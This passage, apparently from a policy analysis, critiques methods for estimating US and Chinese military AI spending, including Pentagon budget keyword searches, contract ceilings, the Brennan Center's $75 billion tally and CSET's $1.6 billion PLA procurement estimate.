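The $4.0 billion and $4.1 billion estimates cover different money, so their similarity is not independent confirmation of either. Cornillie included the later stages of development and $1.3 billion from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Konaev and colleagues left out both, and searched a smaller part of the budget with a much longer list of terms.

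The outside totals exceed the official one because they include AI work that the Pentagon left out and other work that shares a budget line with AI. It is hard to tell how much each contributes. Peltier compared the $1.98 billion for FY2021 with the official $841 million and concluded that the model was counting false positives. That is probably true, but GAO later found that the $841 million was incomplete, so some of the extra $1.1 billion may well have been real AI spending.

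Even for JAIC, which worked only on AI, sources give three different figures for FY2020. Inside Defense reported a request of $268 million, which probably includes money outside R&D. Cornillie found $209 million in the R&D budget. GAO gave JAIC's budget as $242.5 million, which is probably what it eventually received.

### Measuring growth

Even if an analyst repeats the same search every year, the errors can vary, because programme descriptions change and so do the budgets of the large programmes that happen to match. The trend would be more informative if the errors stayed roughly constant.

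Cornillie's five search terms matched activities totalling $1.4 billion in the FY2019 request and $4.0 billion in the FY2020 request. New activities account for only $1.0 billion of that increase. Of the 346 activities that matched in FY2020, 254 had existed the year before. Only 123 activities had matched in FY2019, so at least 131 of those 254 matched for the first time. Cornillie found more than 70 activities whose FY2019 descriptions had no recognisable AI component. Some of these may really have added AI, while others may have added the words to attract money, which Cornillie calls "AI-washing".

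Deltek's count, which includes the full budget of any matching programme, fell by $2.4 billion between FY2023 and FY2025, to $20.9 billion, although the number of matching programmes rose and the official AI figure grew from $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion. The decline came mainly from one or two programmes in each part of the Pentagon, including an Army missile defence programme. Deltek could not tell whether any of the cuts affected AI.

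Peltier's AI total rose by 46 per cent between the FY2020 and FY2021 requests, but the autonomy total fell from $3.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Their sum fell slightly. A change in wording alone could have moved some programmes from one category to the other.

Comparing totals from different methods is even less reliable. Acquisition Talk described a sevenfold rise in AI funding over four years, apparently by comparing Bloomberg Government's $4 billion with an earlier figure of about $600 million. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* reports growth from the same $600 million to $2.5 billion in the FY2021 request, citing the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The $2.5 billion seems to combine about $0.8 billion for AI with $1.7 billion for autonomy. If the $600 million was for AI alone, the like-for-like increase was about 40 per cent rather than fourfold.

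In 2017 the data analytics firm Govini put annual spending on AI, big data and cloud computing at $7.4 billion, according to an article republished by the think tank CNAS (2017). This broader total was about 12 times the $600 million figure for AI from around the same time.

### Contract ceilings and committed money

Contract records usually give both the potential value, which is the most the government could spend under the contract, and the obligated amount, which is what the government has committed so far.

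Researchers writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have published three counts of federal contracts whose descriptions mention "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The second is *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), and the third is *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). The table shows their figures for all three periods.

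| Contracts from | Obligated, all agencies | Potential value, all agencies | Potential value, Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| About five years to 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | $269 million |
| 2022 to 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | $4.3 billion |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | $90.7 billion |

Potential value rose nearly 13-fold between the first two periods, but obligated money rose only 2.6-fold. Larson and colleagues found that the difference came mainly from 226 contracts with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each. Those ceilings add up to $4.1 billion, about 90 per cent of the potential value for 2022 to 2023, and agencies had not yet committed any money to these contracts. For the Pentagon alone, Time reported an increase in committed money from $190 million to $557 million.

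In the latest period, agencies had committed about 8 per cent of the potential value, or $7.2 billion. Even if all of that was the Pentagon's, it comes to about $2.9 billion a year over two and a half years, not far above the $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion that GovExec (2025) gives for the Pentagon's AI funding in FY2025. Dividing the Pentagon's potential value by the same two and a half years would give about $36 billion a year.

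A few contracts can also have a large effect on the total. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the companies that dominate it. One contract with the $10 billion ceiling of Palantir's Army deal would account for about a ninth of the $91.8 billion.

The search misses any contract whose description doesn't mention AI, and it may include some because of the supplier's name. In the first count, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the three suppliers with the most contracts were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. That study reported 663 contracts, with more than $1 billion in professional, scientific and technical services alone. The later studies give 472 contracts and $355 million for the first period, which makes the growth since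 then look steeper.

A separate count by Fortune (2024) found much slower growth. In the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Pentagon awarded about $670 million in AI contracts to nearly 323 companies, 20 per cent more than in 2021 and 2022.

### The $75 billion tally

A larger figure comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, estimate that the costs of AI-related programmes for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis "could surpass $75 billion". They don't itemise the total, but the programmes they discuss alongside it add up to $75 billion:

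- $25 billion that Congress granted for the Golden Dome missile defence system
- up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets for soldiers
- up to $10 billion for Palantir's data and AI software
- about $9 billion that the Air Force plans to spend on autonomous aircraft by 2029
- up to $9 billion for cloud computing

If this is how they reached the total, more than half of it consists of contract ceilings, which can be far above real spending. For example, Microsoft won the headset contract in 2018 but did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army has since reassigned the contract to Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Golden Dome is the only item on the list for which Congress had clearly granted the full sum, and much of that money will presumably pay for interceptors and sensors, not AI.

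The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026), written for a general audience, restates the estimate as a minimum, saying the Pentagon "has allocated at least some $75 billion" to AI-driven programmes since 2016. It says the total could be far larger because the figure leaves out secret programmes and those whose use of AI is unclear. But the amount spent on AI itself could also be far smaller, because the $75 billion includes the non-AI parts of programmes and money that the Pentagon may never spend.

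### Priorities, secret work and weapons

Konaev and colleagues recommend reading their results more as a guide to priorities than as a measure of spending. Comparisons between services within one count are more reliable than the totals, because the same search terms apply to every service. For example, all of the Air Force's AI research money also matched the autonomy terms, compared with 48 per cent of the Army's. That suggests the Army was funding a wider range of AI research, although the two services also describe their programmes differently.

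Keyword searches are riskier as evidence that a topic is missing. Only 11 of the 287 AI components mention "trust", even though many programmes pair soldiers with machines. Konaev and colleagues see this as a gap in the research. They also read the programme descriptions and consulted outside experts, which makes the finding more convincing than the word count alone. However, a short public description may leave out work that a programme does.

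None of these methods can measure secret spending. In 2019 a White House official put military AI spending at close to $1 billion, but Federal News Network reported that the Pentagon kept its overall AI spending classified. Toh and Ayoub note that intelligence organisations within the Pentagon may classify some or all of their AI budgets, and that the military's AI inventories are secret too.

Spending on AI within large weapons programmes is difficult to count even when the programmes are public, because a keyword search misses it if a programme's description doesn't mention AI.

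## Chinese spending estimated from procurement notices

China's published defence budget has no programme descriptions to search for AI, so Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) examined the armed forces' procurement notices from 2020 instead. Their CSET report, *Harnessed Lightning*, estimates that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment.

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated the $1.6 billion for the whole PLA by taking the share of published contracts that concerned AI and applying it to an estimate of the PLA's total equipment spending, rather than by adding up contract prices. The AI contracts with a known price came to only about $49 million over eight months.

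### What a notice records

The PLA publishes procurement notices largely to attract bidders. It launched a procurement website during an anti-corruption drive in which senior officers were accused of corruption in buying supplies, according to IBTimes' *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. Around the same time, it was trying to attract private companies. Both efforts give the PLA a reason to publish contracts that many firms could win. It has less reason to publish an order for a destroyer or a ballistic missile, which only a few state-owned companies can build.

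CSET's collection contains 66,207 notices from 30 March to 1 December 2020. Some record demand, such as a research institute's list of technical requirements or an invitation to bid, and 21,086 record awards. The PLA Ground Force, for example, ordered "drone swarm targets" for about $900,000 and an intelligent packaging system for bullets for $275,000. An award comes later in the spending process than a Pentagon budget request, but it doesn't prove that the supplier delivered or the buyer paid.

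About a quarter of the notices (16,294) are marked confidential or secret and contain less information. These markings are more common on lists of requirements (52 per cent) than on awards (12 per cent), possibly because the PLA often announces no award for sensitive work. If so, more secret spending is missing from the awards than the 12 per cent figure indicates.

Fedasiuk and colleagues used only the public awards and counted 18,354 of them. The PLA's five service branches made 3,726. State-owned defence companies and their subsidiaries made most of the other 14,628, and regional commands, military academies and research institutes made the rest. The largest single buyer of AI-related equipment was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of missiles and satellites. CASC and its subsidiaries awarded 82 AI contracts, more than any branch of the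 PLA.

### From 66,207 notices to $1.6 billion

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| All notices, April to November 2020 | 66,207 |
| Public contract awards | 18,354 |
| Awards with one of 14 keywords in the name | 523 |
| Awards left after manual review | 343 |
| AI-related share of public awards | 1.9% |
| Official defence budget, 2021 | $209 billion |
| Estimated equipment spending, at 41% of the budget | $86 billion |
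| 1.9% of equipment spending | $1.6 billion |

The keywords included "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "unmanned", "automatic", "robot" and "learning". Several also match unrelated purchases. The Chinese word for "learning", for instance, is part of the term for machine learning but also appears in contracts for military education. Fedasiuk and colleagues examined the 523 matches and removed 180, including purchases of intelligent welding systems, automatic drilling equipment and moulds for making drones.

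The 343 remaining contracts still cover a lot besides AI. They include off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring, intelligent power distribution, a "power amplifier and smart pressurizer", switches that protect optical fibre lines, and a project on algorithms for estimating how deep a projectile penetrates.

Vehicles are the largest group, with 121 of the 343 contracts, and the notices rarely make clear whether an aircraft is autonomous or remotely piloted. The $1.6 billion estimate therefore covers spending on AI and autonomy together. Without the vehicles, the share of contracts falls to 1.2 per cent and the estimate to about $1.0 billion, though this leaves out some vehicles that do use AI.

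The search covered only contract names, so it would also have missed any AI product whose name contained none of the keywords. Many of the names it found are vague, such as "smart management systems". Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted the contracts by military use and then had Elicit, an AI research assistant, do the same as a check. Elicit's labels matched theirs in 50 per cent of cases at first and in 62 per cent after they had revised some labels.

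*Harnessed Lightning* contains three different totals for public notices: 49,493, 49,913 and 45,868. Only 49,913, when added to the confidential and secret notices, matches the overall total of 66,207. The paper's breakdown by type of notice also implies 18,573 public awards, 219 more than the number used in the calculation. Using the higher number would barely change the result.

The equipment budget is also an assumption. China last published a detailed breakdown for 2017, when equipment made up 41 per cent of the official budget. Fedasiuk and colleagues assumed the same share for 2021, although the contracts date from 2020 and a footnote describes the $1.6 billion as spending in 2020. China's defence budget had been growing by more than 6 per cent a year, so using the 2020 budget would lower the estimate by roughly $0.1 billion.

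Using SIPRI's broader estimate of Chinese military spending, $252 billion for 2020, changes the result more and in the opposite direction. If 41 per cent of that spending went on equipment, the same method gives about $2.0 billion.

### Applying a share of contracts to a sum of money

Fedasiuk and colleagues found that 1.9 per cent of contracts concerned AI. In the last and weakest step of their estimate, they assumed that AI also accounted for 1.9 per cent of spending. That is true only if AI contracts cost as much on average as the PLA's other contracts.

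Suppose a navy signs 100 contracts in a year, one for a $900 million destroyer and 99 worth $250,000 each. Two of the smaller contracts are for AI software, so AI accounts for 2 per cent of the contracts. Applying that share to the navy's total spending gives an AI estimate of about $18.5 million, roughly 37 times the $500,000 it actually spent.

The estimate of $18.5 million could also be far too low. If the destroyer came with $50 million of AI software for identifying targets, a search of contract names would miss the software.

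The public notices cover purchases as small as toilet seats and ball bearings. They also include some finished combat drones, but Fedasiuk and colleagues suspect that the PLA's largest programmes are classified or otherwise missing from the notices. The $86 billion equipment budget also pays for those programmes.

If the PLA and its suppliers awarded AI contracts at the same rate all year, they would award about 515. Those contracts would have to average about $3.1 million each to reach the estimate of $1.6 billion. The contracts in the sample averaged about $240,000, and the most expensive, for a platform to manage drone data, cost $3 million.

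Only 205 of the 343 contracts had a price. A footnote gives their total as 3.5 billion yuan, or $49 million, but the yuan figure should be about 350 million. That matches both the $49 million, at the exchange rates of the time, and the average contract price of 1.6 or 1.7 million yuan given in *Harnessed Lightning*. A total of 3.5 billion yuan would have been about $500 million, or an average of 17 million yuan per contract. The mistake did not affect the $1.6 billion estimate, because the calculation doesn't use contract prices.

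A simpler estimate uses only the prices. If the 138 contracts without a price cost as much on average as the others, all 343 were worth about $82 million. Extending this from eight months to a full year gives about $123 million, less than a tenth of CSET's estimate.

Adjusting for purchasing power does not close the gap. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that the contracts are small even after this adjustment, but they put the yuan's purchasing power at more than four times the dollar's, probably because they misread a purchasing power parity rate of about four yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the priced contracts come to about $88 million instead of $49 million, and the full-year estimate rises to about $220 million.

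### Whose contracts to count

The estimate also depends on which buyers are counted. Among the five service branches, 188 of 3,726 public contracts concerned AI, or about 5 per cent. Applying that share to the $86 billion gives $4.3 billion. Among all other buyers, the share was 155 of 14,628, or about 1.1 per cent, which gives $0.9 billion.

| Method | Estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| Priced contracts, scaled up to all 343 and to 12 months | $0.12 billion |
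| AI share among buyers outside the service branches | $0.9 billion |
| AI share of all public contracts, without vehicles | $1.0 billion |
| AI share of all public contracts (CSET's estimate) | $1.6 billion |
| CSET's share applied to SIPRI's total for China | $2.0 billion |
| AI share among the five service branches | $4.3 billion |

There is a good argument for counting only the service branches' purchases. The defence budget funds the PLA, and state-owned companies buy parts largely to fulfil their own orders. If CASC buys a sensor for a satellite and then sells the satellite to the PLA, the satellite's price already includes the sensor, so counting both contracts counts the same military spending twice.

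The notices are also not a representative sample of the service branches' spending. The Air Force and the Rocket Force, which operate many of the PLA's aircraft and missiles, awarded only 268 of the 3,726 contracts. The Strategic Support Force, then responsible for space, cyber and information warfare, awarded 1,674. The Ground Force had the highest AI share, at 8.5 per cent, but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not weight the branches' shares by spending because they did not know how much of the equipment budget each branch received.

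The estimates based on shares all have the problem of converting a number of contracts into a sum of money. The $0.12 billion estimate avoids this problem but leaves out everything the PLA buys without a public notice. It is a rough estimate of the value of AI contracts in CSET's public sample, while the others are meant to cover AI spending across the PLA.

### Is $1.6 billion a floor?

Fedasiuk and colleagues call their estimate a floor. They say true spending is probably higher because more of the money for a new technology goes into R&D than into buying finished products, and because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified.

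Both are good reasons to think the notices miss a lot of AI spending. But the $1.6 billion estimate already includes a large allowance for unseen purchases, because it is 1.9 per cent of the whole equipment budget, including the secret parts. It is a minimum only if AI accounts for at least 1.9 per cent of that budget, a condition Fedasiuk and colleagues state in a footnote.

That may be true. A modern missile or warship can contain expensive software for recognising targets, and the PLA may well put its most ambitious AI work into secret programmes. But most of a warship's cost probably goes on its hull, engines and conventional weapons. The notices contain too little information about secret programmes and major weapons to settle the question.

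The only minimum that comes directly from the notices is the $49 million in priced contracts from April to November 2020. It is a minimum only for AI as CSET broadly defines it, and it includes purchases by state-owned companies. The $1.6 billion is better described as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

CSET was confident in the size of its estimate mainly because an earlier study had used public finance data to put a ceiling of $2.7 billion on Chinese defence-related AI research in 2018. Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded from the two figures that China's annual military AI spending was in the low billions of dollars, and probably similar to US spending. However, the two figures form a reliable range only if the $1.6 billion is a floor.

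### The 2025 study of contract awards

Four years later, CSET studied a larger collection of notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related awards from January 2023 to December 2024. It examines who supplies the PLA with AI and does not estimate the PLA's total AI spending.

The researchers searched for notices using a list of several hundred Chinese keywords, then classified each match in two ways. They checked the project's title for words associated with AI or with other subjects, and they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, to judge whether the notice met CSET's definition. If the two methods disagreed, a person read the notice and decided. This is more careful than a search alone, and a person can repeat the check on any notice.

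The definition is still broad. It covers anything that "may involve" developing or using AI, hardware that may contain or support AI, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. It includes autonomous vehicles, virtual reality systems and some logistics systems, but not medical products. In the title search, words as general as "software", "computing" and "cloud platform" counted as signs of AI, while "equipment", "maintenance" and "communication" counted as signs of something else. The 2020 study had counted many contracts for predictive maintenance, so the two collections differ in what they include as well as in size.

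Of the 2,857 awards, 2,090 listed a price, totaling $535.5 million. These averaged about $256,000, close to the 2020 average of $240,000, so the public record still consisted mostly of small contracts. In one of the larger contracts, a research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) received $5.1 million to build a system for gathering and using large amounts of data.

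McFaul and colleagues call the $535.5 million a small fraction of China's military spending and warn that their collection may not be representative. They do not scale it up. If contracts without a listed price cost the same on average as those with one, as assumed for 2020, the total is about $730 million for the two years, or $370 million a year. The collection is missing some notices from January to April 2023. If it had none from those four months, the annual figure would be about $440 million.

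That is roughly three to four times the $123 million for 2020, but spending may not have grown that much, because the 2025 study used a different definition and far more keywords. It would probably have found more contracts even if the PLA's purchases had not changed.

An outsider also cannot repeat the $1.6 billion calculation for 2023 and 2024, because it requires the total number of public awards in those years, AI-related or not. McFaul and colleagues report only that their documents are a small fraction of all the procurement documents the PLA published.

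The paper's results can be used to test the method behind the $1.6 billion estimate. The paper divides the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts into three groups and reports the total and average contract value for each. Dividing a group's total by its average gives the number of its contracts that have a price.

| Type of supplier | Contracts with a price | Share of contracts | Total value | Share of value |
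|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 325 | 27% | $242.9 million | 63% |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 593 | 50% | $100.8 million | 26% |
| Universities and research institutes | 269 | 23% | $43.4 million | 11% |

State-owned companies won about a quarter of these contracts but nearly two thirds of the money. Estimating their income from their share of contracts would therefore have given less than half the true figure. These contracts were all fairly similar purchases from one set of AI notices, so the error could easily be larger when comparing AI software with warships and missiles.

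The difference also matters for CSET's main finding about suppliers, that companies without declared state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, which suggests that the PLA is drawing on newer commercial firms as well as its traditional suppliers. But the established state companies are still well ahead by value. CETC won 90 contracts, while the most successful company without declared state ownership, the speech recognition firm iFlytek Digital, won 20.

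### Did spending grow between 2023 and 2024?

McFaul and colleagues compared the May-to-December periods of both years to avoid the gap in early 2023. The number of AI-related awards rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 to 1,249, though they report the increase as 16 per cent. The value of the priced contracts rose 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

They conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its purchases of AI. That is reasonable, but the PLA could also have published a larger share of what it bought. In 2024 China introduced regulations on competitive bidding for military equipment, which SecurityWeek links to a wider tightening of oversight. If the rules led some units to advertise contracts they would previously have awarded privately, the number of notices would have risen without any extra spending.

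The totals also depend heavily on a few months. The May to December periods account for $346 million of the $535.5 million. The other $189.5 million, more than a third, comes from January to April, even though part of the 2023 data for those months is missing. Those months contain only about 570 of the 2,857 notices, so a few large contracts may largely explain their high share of the spending. A $20 million change between two eight-month periods is small by comparison and is weak evidence of a trend.

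### The 2026 study of requests for proposals

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA issues these requests before it awards a contract. They describe what a military unit wants, so they usually contain more technical detail than award notices. But the PLA may never have bought the product, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests led to a working system.

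The requests are often specific. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Several requests were for AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, which Probasco and colleagues connect with China's concern about American submarines.

Most of the projects had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues therefore think many were prototypes or trial purchases. They found no requests for major weapons systems, which supports the suspicion in *Harnessed Lightning* that the PLA buys its most expensive equipment through other channels. This makes public notices a poor basis for estimating spending through those channels.

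The study doesn't add up the budgets in the requests, so it gives no spending total. It concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles, satellites and computer chips to later studies. Even a total for the requests it covers would therefore omit some of the most expensive categories.

A total would also depend on difficult decisions about what counts as AI. Several requests for satellite tracking mention "algorithms" that might use only conventional orbital calculations. Many cyber requests describe large-scale data collection without mentioning AI. Probasco and colleagues generally included the doubtful cases. Including them makes sense in a study of what the PLA is interested in, but it would inflate a spending estimate.

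The 2025 study includes about three times as many requests as awards. This ratio does not show how many projects failed, because the PLA may publish several documents for one project, such as an announcement that it intends to buy something, followed by an invitation to bid. It may also make an award without publishing it. Researchers would have to match each request with its award to measure how much of the requested work went ahead, and neither study reports having done so.

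The requests can show which products PLA units wanted, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how much the PLA spent on chips overall. Units have requested chips made by the American companies Nvidia and AMD and language models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, used such documents in the debate over export controls, as a committee of the US House of Representatives prepared to discuss a package of bills on the subject.

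### Who can still check the notices

The evidence has become harder to access. CSET published the raw award data for *Harnessed Lightning* on GitHub, so other researchers can search the 2020 contracts themselves and check how CSET classified them. Probasco and colleagues report that the documents for the newer requests "are no longer accessible online". They also omit references to individual requests, partly because the documents are sensitive, and ask readers with questions to contact them.

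They do not explain why the requests disappeared. Some Chinese websites now block visitors from abroad, but an agency may also remove tenders after bidding closes. Either way, outsiders who did not save copies cannot easily check CSET's findings or apply a narrower definition of AI to the same documents.

Researchers increasingly depend on private archives instead. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes a WireScreen report on the PLA's attempts to buy advanced AI chips between 2019 and 2025. WireScreen is a company that collects data on Chinese businesses. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) advertises a collection of more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020, nearly 13 times as many as CSET had for its first study.

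Datenna found 1,617 tenders by searching for two Chinese words, meaning "smart" and "intelligence". If the tenders cover the same years as the full collection, they are about 0.2 per cent of it. Applying that share to the $86 billion equipment budget, as CSET did with its 1.9 per cent, would give about $160 million a year instead of CSET's $1.6 billion.

The lower figure isn't necessarily better, because Datenna used two keywords where CSET used 14, and its collection may include many documents other than contract awards. The tenfold difference comes entirely from which notices the analyst collects and which words they search for. Even with a larger archive, estimators would still need the prices of the contracts and some idea of how much the PLA buys without publishing a notice.

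## Chinese spending inferred from public finance totals

China's public finance totals should include much of the spending on secret work that never appears in a procurement notice. An analyst can subtract the spending the government explains from the total and treat the remainder as a rough upper limit on secret military spending. Acharya and Arnold used this method in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (CSET, 2019) and estimated that China spent between $300 million and $2.7 billion on defence-related AI research and development in 2018.

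They mainly wanted to test claims that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. They concluded that it spent a few billion dollars on civilian and military AI R&D combined, or at most closer to $10 billion. The military portion was the least certain.

### From the science budget to $2.7 billion

| Step | Amount in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Public spending on science and technology | 832.7 billion yuan |
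| Spending that the Ministry of Finance itemises | 523.9 billion yuan |
| Unexplained remainder | 308.8 billion yuan |
| R&D, at 60% of the remainder | About 185 billion yuan |
| AI, at 1% of that R&D | About 1.8 billion yuan ($300 million) |
| AI, at 10% of that R&D | About 19 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) |

The ministry's accounts do not label the remainder as military. Acharya and Arnold relied on a 2014 article in *Science* by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, who attributed 105.9 billion yuan of undisclosed central government science spending in 2011 to defence agencies. Sun and Cao estimated that 57.5 per cent of that money went on R&D, which is where the 60 per cent comes from.

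Acharya and Arnold thought it "highly unlikely" that the whole remainder of 308.8 billion yuan was military, but they assumed it was in order to get an upper limit. Both ends of their range, $300 million and $2.7 billion, rest on this assumption and differ only in the AI share, so $300 million isn't a minimum. If half of the remainder was military, the range would be about $130 million to $1.3 billion.

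Most of the remainder was local government money. A footnote divides the remainder into 88 billion yuan from the central government and 300 billion from local governments, but these add up to 388 billion, not 308.8 billion. The smaller total matches the ministry's figures, so the local part was presumably about 221 billion. Sun and Cao had studied only central spending. If only the central money was military, the range falls to between about $80 million and $770 million.

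Acharya and Arnold included the local money because, without it, defence science spending would have shrunk from about 106 billion yuan in 2011 to 88 billion in 2018, which they found hard to believe. But if all of it is included, defence R&D would have tripled in seven years, growing by 17 per cent a year, which seems too fast. China's public R&D as a whole grew by about 12.7 per cent a year between 2011 and 2017. At that rate, defence R&D would have reached about 140 billion yuan in 2018, and the ceiling for AI would be $2.0 billion.

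A later estimate gives some support to the larger sum. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *China Defense Spending Estimate Method*, put defence-related R&D outside China's official defence budget at 250.5 billion yuan in 2024. If that spending grew by 7 per cent a year from 2018, it was about 167 billion yuan in 2018, not far below Acharya and Arnold's 185 billion.

The two estimates aren't fully independent, though. Fravel and colleagues built theirs from defence industries and national research programmes, but they checked it against SIPRI's, and SIPRI too assumes that unexplained R&D is military.

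### Where the 1 to 10 per cent comes from

Acharya and Arnold had no data on how the Chinese military divides its research money among technologies. They assumed the military gives AI about the same share as civilian agencies do, and measured that share in two civilian programmes.

Acharya and Arnold based their estimate for basic research on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. A keyword search of a database of its 2018 grants, worth $3.8 billion, found 1,268 grants related to AI, worth $118 million, or 3.1 per cent of the total. In the foundation's own figures for its main programme, AI's share was 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent when combined with automation. Acharya and Arnold settled on an AI share of 1 to 3 per cent.

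For applied research and development they used the National Key R&D Programmes, which invite researchers and companies to propose projects on set topics. They reviewed 40 calls for proposals, worth 13.6 billion yuan and covering 594 sub-projects, and applied two tests:

- A strict test looked for explicit references to AI, AI methods or intelligent systems, and matched 22 sub-projects.
- A generous test also accepted words such as "smart", "robot" and "autonomous", and matched 85.

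The calls did not list how much each sub-project would receive. Acharya and Arnold assumed that every sub-project within a programme got an equal amount. On that assumption, sub-projects that met the strict test accounted for 3 per cent of the money, and those that met the generous test accounted for 13 per cent. They then cut the upper figure to 10 per cent because many of the sub-projects that met only the generous test were for robots or "smart" infrastructure, where most of the money would probably pay for hardware.

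The low end of the military range uses AI's 1 per cent share of civilian basic research, and the high end uses its 10 per cent share of applied research. The 1 per cent looks too low even if the military resembles civilian agencies, because Acharya and Arnold's figures put AI at between 2.7 and 8.9 per cent of all civilian R&D. An armed force also probably does less basic research than a science ministry. Applying 2.7 and 8.9 per cent to the 185 billion yuan gives $0.7 billion to $2.4 billion.

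On the other hand, they also found a share of 13 per cent, and using that instead of 10 per cent would raise the ceiling to $3.5 billion.

The PLA may also well spend a different share of its research budget on AI than civilian agencies do. It has shown a strong interest in AI, which could raise the share, but it also has to pay for research on missiles, submarines and aircraft engines. Acharya and Arnold say only that they had no evidence of a large difference in either direction. They rated the military estimate "very low certainty" and asked readers to treat their figures only as rough orders of magnitude. They also asked readers not to cite figures for individual categories, such as the $2.7 billion, in isolation.

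The calculation also does not cover all military research. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the official defence budget omits "some" military R&D. That implies that the rest is inside the defence budget, where a search of the science budget would miss it. The $2.7 billion is therefore a plausible upper limit only for AI research within the unexplained science money. The PLA's total spending on AI research, and on AI overall, could be higher.

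### Joining the ceiling to the floor

In 2021 CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* cited the $2.7 billion alongside its own estimate of $1.6 billion, which came from a very different method, applying the AI share of published contracts to China's equipment budget. It argued that if the PLA spends "between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion" a year on AI, it probably spends about as much as the US military.

| | $1.6 billion | $2.7 billion |
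|---|---|---|
| Kind of spending | Equipment purchases | R&D |
| Year | 2020 contracts, 2021 budget | 2018 |
| Where the money comes from | Official defence budget | Unexplained part of the science budget |
| AI share | 1.9%, from a count of military contracts | 10%, from civilian research programmes |
| What counts as AI | AI and autonomy, including drones | AI, "smart" systems and some robotics |
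| Meant as | A floor | A ceiling |

CSET's estimates of at least $1.6 billion for buying AI and at most $2.7 billion for researching it cover different spending, so they are not the low and high ends of a range for the total. China could spend $1.6 billion on buying AI and another $2 billion on researching it, or $3.6 billion in all, without contradicting either estimate.

Adding the two kinds of spending makes more sense. With $1.6 billion for purchases and between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion for research, the total is $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion. This total still combines figures from different years and has all the weaknesses of both estimates.

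The conclusion that China and the United States spend similar amounts is also imprecise. CSET cited estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese range is about twice the Pentagon's AI spending, but only a little over half of the combined total. The combined total is the better comparison for the $1.6 billion Chinese estimate, because more than a third of the contracts used to produce that estimate were for vehicles.

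CSET's executive summary omits the $2.7 billion figure, saying only that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year, but it keeps the claim that Chinese and US spending are roughly equal. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* reported that researchers had looked at more than 18,300 contracts and estimated annual spending of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. A reader would naturally assume that both numbers came from the contracts.

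### What China's defence budget leaves out

The $1.6 billion estimate also depends on the size of China's defence budget, which is disputed. According to CSIS, the official budget leaves out part of the space programme, funds for mobilising the country in wartime, recruitment bonuses for students, the running costs of provincial bases and some R&D. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission, has a separate budget. But the official figure also includes some costs that other countries usually fund outside their defence budgets, such as disaster relief and offices for retired senior officers.

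SIPRI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) publish totals that try to correct for this. CSIS reports their latest figures, which are for 2025. The U.S. Department of Defense's most recent estimate, in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), is for 2024.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget | $231 billion | $246.5 billion |
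| SIPRI | $313.7 billion | $335.5 billion |
| IISS | $325 billion | $341 billion |
| Pentagon | $304 billion to $377 billion | Not yet published |

SIPRI and IISS estimate that China's military spending is between 36 and 41 per cent above the official budget, and both estimates fall within the Pentagon's range of 32 to 63 per cent. The Pentagon starts with the official budget and adds the People's Armed Police, provincial security, veterans' affairs, mobilisation, defence-related R&D and capital spending.

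The Pentagon's estimate for the previous year, 2023, was higher, at $330 billion to $450 billion, according to Bertuca (2024), *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B*. The top of the range then fell by $73 billion, although China's announced budget rose. A change of method probably explains more of the fall than any change in China, because the earlier range reflected both market exchange rates and purchasing power.

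### The $700 billion dispute

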